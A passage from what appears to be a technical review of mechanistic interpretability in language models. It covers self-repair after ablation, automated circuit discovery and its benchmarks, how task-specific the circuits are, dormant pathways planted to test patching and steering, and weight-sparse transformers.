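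The trend also appeared when the damage came from storing the heads' weights at low precision, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the direct loss that remained rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do noticeable damage in a larger one.

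Size is probably not the only factor. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model made up for about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, compared with 32% for the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the type of damage and the task may matter as much as the number of parameters.

### Correcting a score

Each account implies a different correction. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.6 because another part compensates for the remaining 0.4.

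If the other part was dormant in the intact model, the head was supplying the full 1, so the ablation effect of 0.6 understates its contribution. Removing the head while freezing the other part at its intact output gives the correct value of 1. If the other part instead always cancels 40% of what the head writes, the head's net contribution is 0.6 and the ablation effect needs no correction. Freezing the other part would again give 1, because it would keep subtracting 0.4 after the head was gone. That would overstate the head's net contribution, because it measures what the head writes before the cancellation.

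Researchers need to know what the compensating part does in the intact model before they correct for it. In GPT-2 small, the backups as a group already supported the right name, so it is reasonable to freeze them. When they are frozen, the damage from removing the three name movers rises from 0.28 to 0.85. Freezing negative name mover 10.7 would be harder to justify, because this head opposes the name movers even in the intact model.

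Removing the main parts and their backups together measures how much the model relies on the whole group, but it does not show how much each part contributed before the removal. Gupta and colleagues report the lost direct contribution and the remaining damage separately instead of choosing a single corrected score. Under the dose law, a researcher could similarly report the gains of the later units alongside the damage.

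## Circuits for six tasks compared with one another

Even when corrected for self-repair, an ablation score measures only how much a part matters for one task. GPT-2 small's name movers might matter just as much for arithmetic. Checking this requires circuits for several tasks. Tracing each one by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for name completion, takes too long, so researchers use automatic searches.

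### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced a search algorithm called ACDC. It requires prompts on which the model shows a behaviour and altered prompts on which it does not. One test case was the year task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a later year. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

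1. Start with the whole network and go to the component nearest the output.
2. Take one connection into that component and replace the value it carries with its value on the altered prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the reduced network. If it has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
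4. Repeat this for every other connection into the component, then move on to the next component.

On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five component types in the manual circuit. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. For name completion, it did worse when it tracked the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tried the connections.

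In an OR gate, for example, ACDC removes the branch it tries first and keeps the one it tries last.

Searching more thoroughly is difficult. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) distinguish a minimal circuit, which stops working if it loses any of its neurons, from a minimum circuit, the smallest working circuit in the network. A network may have a minimal circuit of 100 neurons and a completely different one of ten. They proved that many versions of the search for small circuits are NP-hard in multilayer perceptrons, which almost certainly means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. The search remains hard even when the number of layers is limited, and many versions are hard even to approximate.

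These proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also describe a more modest goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but is known to fail if one particular neuron is removed. Such a circuit is easy to find by removing neurons in any fixed order until the behaviour changes, then putting the last one back. It may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

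### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from slopes:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is a component's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∂L/∂a is the slope of the performance measure L with respect to that output. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all components. To score a connection, researchers multiply the change in the sending component's output by the slope at the receiving component's input.

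The estimate is exact if performance is linear between a and a′, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose L = min(a, 1), so performance rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 and a′ is 0, replacing the output lowers performance from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, a takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. In a language model, the method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, so a component's output may not change as evenly as it does here.

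Blending whole prompts also changes what the score measures. In the network whose output is q + (1 − q) × b, ablating either q or the backup b alone gives a score of zero when both start at 1. But if both fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the prompt changes, the output's average slope with respect to each is one half, so integrated gradients divide the credit equally, as Shapley values do.

A newer method, relevance patching, uses the same product but treats some nonlinear steps as constants when calculating the slope, such as the attention pattern and the normalisation scale. It needs only one backward pass.

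### The benchmark for circuit searches

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares these methods on a public leaderboard, using test prompts that stay private. Each method ranks a model's connections or components. The benchmark keeps the top share k, replaces everything else with values from altered prompts, and calculates the faithfulness f(k). It does this for many sizes and summarises the results in two scores:

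CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high CPR means the selected parts strongly support the right answer. CMD, the score used earlier to compare optimal constants with other replacement values, is 0 when the selected parts match the full model perfectly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying parts that strongly oppose the right answer, because including them lowers f.

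*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives CMD scores for Llama 3.1 averaged over five tasks:

| Method | Parts ranked | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Connections | 0.10 |
| Relevance patching | Connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | Components | 0.45 |
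| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Components | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients did not improve the average for connections, despite fixing the flaw in the simple formula. Ranking connections instead of whole components made a much larger difference.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that topped the leaderboard in September 2026. The method gives every part of the network a score and trains the scores by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, replaces the values of the others with values from an altered prompt, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. This produces a single ranking of the parts that works for circuits of every size.

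Arora and colleagues' method had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so these circuits typically favour the right answer far more than the model does, probably because they leave out parts that oppose it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide failures at others. They also note that CPR gives most weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. On an alternative score that rewards small circuits for choosing the right answer, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of part.

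Benchmark rankings call for some caution. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) edited known circuits to create alternatives of equal size and found that the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well sometimes scored higher on faithfulness. They attribute this to replacing everything outside the circuit, which changes the conditions in which the remaining parts operate.

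Random variation is another concern. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, found that some apparent differences between methods lack statistical support. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple formula gives the number of tests that guarantees a margin of error ε with a confidence of 1 − δ:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 takes over 18,000. Comparing two methods on the same prompts can take fewer.

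### Six tasks in five models

All of these scores come from testing a circuit on the task for which researchers found it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani also test each circuit on other tasks. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B.

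Li and Subramani looked for two kinds of circuit in each model. One kind was made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these units. The other was made up of single MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with integrated gradients or relevance patching and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit S contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

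Their first measure is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit Cᵢ that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

They then set the units in S to zero and tested the model on 200 new questions. As a control, they removed random units from outside the circuit, matched in number and type. Their necessity score subtracts the damage done by the control:

necessity = (accuracy without the control units − accuracy without S) / intact accuracy

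If the intact model scores 100%, removing the control lowers this to 90% and removing the circuit lowers it to 30%, necessity is 0.6.

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

A gap near zero means that removing the addition circuit, for example, harms addition no more than removing the circuit for science questions does.

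### Components recur, neurons are specific

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

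Component circuits contain mostly the same parts across prompts, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Both results hold when ablation replaces values with a mean instead of zero. This check matters because this choice strongly affected the results for the name-completion circuit.

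The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where relevance patching gave gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Asiaee's formula guarantees an accuracy measured on 200 questions only to within about 10 points, so small gaps for a single model and task mean little. The averages over all 30 combinations are more reliable.

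The size of the component circuits explains only part of their low specificity. With integrated gradients, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B it included all 28. Circuits that contain so many of the MLP blocks are bound to overlap. Their necessity scores are also doubtful, because too few MLP blocks remain outside them for a control of the same type. Even when Li and Subramani shrank the circuits by keeping only the top 5% of components instead of 10%, most were still not specific.

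Two tasks were exceptions. Circuits for true-or-false logic had low necessity, partly because some models did little better than guessing even when intact. Removing the neuron circuit for name completion did not affect accuracy on that task. Neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which were mainly responsible for choosing the name in GPT-2 small.

An additional test in Gemma 2 2B suggests another reason. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to re-express a model's activity as many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features shared across name-completion prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. The shared features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name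 differ from prompt to prompt.

### The method can matter more than the task

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number in either. Component circuits found by the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits found by integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 70 components each would share 26 components at an overlap of 0.23 and 50 at 0.56.

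Integrated gradients tend to select MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. This makes circuits for unrelated tasks look alike, and in Gemma the circuits for logic and name completion were identical. Arora and colleagues also found that weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from their own method, but the rankings of attention heads were mostly similar.

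It is hard to say which method is right. Component circuits from integrated gradients had much higher necessity, which suggests that the method finds parts the models rely on heavily. Relevance patching found slightly more specific circuits, but removing them did little more damage than removing random parts. A researcher who used only one method could easily mistake its biases for facts about how the model performs the task.

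### When every task needs the same part

If removing a part lowers accuracy from 100% to 10% on all six tasks, while removing random parts doesn't lower it, the part has a necessity of 0.9 for every task and a specificity gap of zero. Each necessity score is correct, because the model does rely on the part for that task. But it would be wrong to call the part an addition mechanism when the other five tasks depend on it equally. Similarly, a transistor that every video game needs isn't responsible for one particular game.

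A random control cannot detect this problem, because a part that every task needs also matters more than an average part does. Only a comparison with other tasks can distinguish such a part from one that is specific to the task being studied.

Li and Subramani looked for such general parts by dividing each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, counting only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, as removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

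In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the question. Another attended more to the relevant parts of the text, such as the digits in addition problems (34%) or the names in name-completion sentences (47%). That head may perform the same useful operation for many tasks, in which case its presence in every circuit would reflect how the model works and not a failure of the search.

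Shared components are therefore weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues had found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's name-completion circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and concluded that the model reuses an algorithm. They may be right, but Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have little in common. Testing the shared heads on an unrelated task would help show whether they implement an algorithm common to the two tasks or do general processing that many tasks use.

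### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* seems to give a more optimistic picture of neuron circuits. It studies subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". With relevance patching, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

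This is compatible with a reuse of only 3.9%, because reuse is measured as a share of a very large circuit. The top 10% of about 230,000 neurons is 23,000, and 3.9% of that is nearly 900. A few hundred of those could produce most of the circuit's effect while the other 22,000 neurons in the circuit vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani's results support this, since removing the recurring neurons usually did a lot of damage. But the generous 10% cut-off cannot fully explain the low reuse, because neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size they tried.

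The two papers also set different requirements for a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* selects neurons by their average score over 300 training pairs and averages faithfulness over 40 new ones, so it does not measure whether the same neurons matter for each sentence. Its sentences follow four simple templates, and it treats a neuron at each word position as a separate unit. These choices make it easier to find neurons with a consistent role than in science questions, where the wording and subject change. It ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and may provide much of what the model needs. It does not test whether removing the circuit harms performance on other tasks.

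Some neurons do have a consistent role across varied questions. The same paper traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons, one of which seemed to help the model name a capital. Multiplying that neuron's activity by a chosen factor between 0 and 2 could change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

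The results on sparse autoencoders conflict more directly. The neuron paper finds that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of features, but Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about ten times larger than their feature circuits, with an average of 2,242 neurons compared with 226 features. Most of this difference comes from their cut-off. They kept 10% of all neurons but only 10% of the features whose activity changed between the original and altered prompts, so each prompt's circuit had about 24,000 neurons or 1,100 to 3,100 features. A fair comparison would use the smallest circuit of each kind that reaches the same faithfulness.

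The evidence therefore supports small neuron circuits for simple, repetitive tasks but gives no reason to expect one fixed set of neurons to explain a varied task. Researchers could test whether the 200 agreement neurons are specific to agreement by removing them and running the model on Li and Subramani's six tasks.

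## Language models with planted hidden pathways

An ablation score shows how the intact network works only if the ablated network still works in much the same way. Training determines how a network responds to the patterns of activity that its training inputs produce, but hardly constrains its response to other patterns. If ablation produces such patterns, later layers may use connections that no ordinary input activates, and the score may depend on those connections.

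Most research on this problem concerns swapping and steering rather than removal. Swapping replaces some of the model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, to test whether the model then gives the second prompt's answer. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity that should push it towards a chosen answer.

Even swapping in natural values can create an unnatural state. Suppose the activity of two neurons always stays within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the neurons' axes rule this out. They also found that three common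 methods, including steering, moved the activity of language models away from its natural distribution.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call such a departure "divergence", and it can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activity h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to h doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh.

Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, which ordinary inputs leave inactive. In their example, a layer's activity consists of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

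- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and answers A if the total is above zero. Each class has two possible inputs. To steer from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the classes' average activity, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| | Activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
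| First A input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the A inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

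Steering appears to work perfectly because it changes both B inputs to A. But it changes the first B input only through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

In the last row, which follows from the same weights, the average of two A inputs gets a total of zero, so the network no longer answers A. Mean ablation that replaces the layer's activity with this average would therefore destroy the network's ability to recognise A, even though the average comes entirely from A inputs.

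A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment does not reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. After steering, the first B input gets the answer C when this signal exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural inputs a signal below 1 never produces that answer. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or below would miss this effect.

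Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Which units produce a behaviour matters for explaining how a model normally works, but may not matter to someone who only wants to control it. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty to the search for the activity to swap, without making the swaps less accurate. They acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

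### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way to activate a hidden pathway. Their smallest example turns an input x into the hidden activity (x, 0, x) and calculates

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. The network copies x through h₃, and h₁ has no effect. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it stays at zero but would affect the output if it changed.

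We can run the network on the input 1 and swap in activity from the input 5 only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the right answer without changing h₃, because along this direction the difference in h₁ between the two inputs also changes h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activity changes the answer. The swap was meant to reverse the signal for which name comes first. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers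 the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the original answer. Makelov and colleagues call the direction an illusion and expect many MLP blocks to contain one. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

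Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They show that h₃ in the small example also fails the test for ignored parts, although it is the unit that normally carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of h₃'s direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so swapping from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8.

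They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a change of this size in the logit difference still matters, because three such components together could reverse the answer.

The criticism of the test is sound, but it does not weaken the comparison with the whole MLP block. If the block normally carried the position signal, swapping all of its activity should have helped reverse that signal. The block could contain two signals that normally cancel, as Makelov and colleagues concede, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect.

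### Planting pathways in four models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made it possible to check which mechanism produced a given answer by building hidden pathways into four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

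Each planted unit reads the activity x that enters a later MLP block at the last token and calculates

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b just above the highest value of u·x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x over the threshold, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

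They planted 24 units at a time and connected them to the output in one of four ways:

- Silent: new units write directly towards an answer or another token.
- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

They then swapped or steered the residual stream at an earlier layer and ran each intervention with the planted pathways switched on and off. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the other prompt. A success counts as wrong-mechanism if the answer reverses when the pathways are off. For example, if the logit difference in favour of the new answer is 2 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, the pathways produced the success.

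The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which differed in model, task, layer, type of pathway and random seed. Testing many configurations was useful because the results from individual ones were unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

### Distance from normal activity

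A natural way to detect successes that come from the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the intervention moves activity from normal at the place where it is applied. Liu and Chen tested this measure using the AUC (also written AUROC), which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one.

On the "he" or "she" task, two measures of distance from normal activity did worse than guessing at detecting successes that used the wrong mechanism, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. These successes tended to be closer to normal activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

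Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activity normally varies in each direction, was inconsistent, with AUCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses this distance to flag suspicious swaps, so its flag could easily miss a hidden pathway.

### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers. They first record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the last token on prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each neuron to that range, and calculate

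hidden-pathway contribution = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer, and negative results count as zero. In an invented case, a margin of 3 falls to 0.5 and the typical margin is 2.5, so the contribution is 1.

A variant handles unusual combinations of normal values by first moving each layer's activity to the nearest pattern that fits 30 similar natural examples. The table compares both versions with one of the distance measures. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed ones, which push individual neurons out of their normal range.

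| Model and task | Distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range | Variant, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
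| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its normal value of zero switches it off, which nearly matches Liu and Chen's definition of a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test. Simple clamping mostly failed that test. The variant helped in the larger models, except on Qwen's "he" or "she" task.

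Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it succeeded less often, but even with the penalty, at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task came from visible pathways.

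### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models and counted successes with a contribution above 1. These made up at most 0.8% of any standard method's successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the main directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, barring it from one of these directions still left 2,232 successes, none with a contribution above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the barred direction, so no hidden pathway is needed to explain these successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes under this restriction on the "is" or "are" task had a contribution above 1, including 49 of 154 in one setting. All of these occurred at the last token and involved neurons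 that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because clamping can also trigger compensation that distorts the result.

The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The low rates do not settle the earlier dispute either. Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer illusions, whereas the disputed direction was inside an MLP block.

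### What applies to removing parts

The general risk also applies to ablation, since replacing activations with zeros or means can put a network into an off-distribution state. A hidden pathway could then make the damage look smaller by supplying the right answer, or larger by supplying a wrong one. Spoofing is different because even a normal replacement value can mislead later layers.

The mechanism in Makelov and colleagues' small network applies to some removals but not others. Zeroing the network's hidden units one at a time correctly shows that only the loss of h₃ changes the output. But for an input of 1, removing the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to −1 + 1 = 0. The direction would appear completely necessary, although the network never uses it to carry the signal. Removing directions therefore calls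 for more caution than removing whole heads or blocks.

Optimal ablation may carry a similar risk, because it fits its constants by gradient descent, and the DAS results show that such a search can find hidden pathways. The risk is probably smaller because a single constant, unlike a swap, cannot vary with the input, but Liu and Chen did not test this.

These detection rates do not apply to ordinary removals. A swap should produce a particular new answer, so a researcher can define success and investigate what caused it. With an ordinary removal, the researcher can predict only some loss of performance. Many of the steered interventions were also much stronger than natural differences between prompts, like the extreme doses described earlier, so they may activate hidden pathways more often than a removal would.

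A researcher also cannot infer the effect of removing a part from the effect of swapping it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that the two experiments measure different quantities, and that redundancy often makes them differ. Swapping a part may change the answer even though the model can do without that part. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found gaps of 0.224 to 0.852 in all five cases it examined.

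An effect measured in one state of a network may still hold in another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) changed an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small and tested whether a fixed change in a name mover's output still had the same effect. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

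Researchers could adapt the clamping test to removals by checking how much of the remaining performance depends on unusual activity in later layers. The adapted test would also need to clamp attention heads, because Liu and Chen's version clamps only MLP neurons and would miss GPT-2 small's backup name movers, which are attention heads. Even then, a high score would not distinguish a backup that the model developed during training from a pathway that happens to give the right answer only because of the ablation.

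## Networks trained so that parts can be removed cleanly

Ordinary training rarely prepares a network to work with parts missing, so an ablation score can include the network's response to an unfamiliar state. Two lines of research try to avoid this by including removal in training. One trains new networks with so few connections that small circuits can work alone. The other learns to divide a trained network's weights into pieces, most of which the network doesn't need for any given input.

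### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

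They then searched for circuits on 20 simple tasks, in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Their nodes were very small: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was one nonzero weight. They left the model's weights alone and gave each node an adjustable number τ, which acts as a switch:

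node's output = x if τ > 0, and x̄ otherwise

Here x is the node's normal output and x̄ is its mean over the training text. Gradient descent then adjusted every τ to minimise

task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where a larger k produces a smaller circuit. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so they substituted the slope of a smooth curve when calculating gradients. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Finally, they fitted two numbers that rescale and shift the circuit's logits, a step they are not sure is justified.

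The simplest circuit closes a string. Python allows single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

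At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which is an ordinary model with nearly all its weights nonzero. The two models predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact sparse model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit led to a successful prediction. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average should therefore become too small in a long list, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is good evidence for the circuit because it does not depend on any replacement value.

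The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

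### Redundancy in sparse networks

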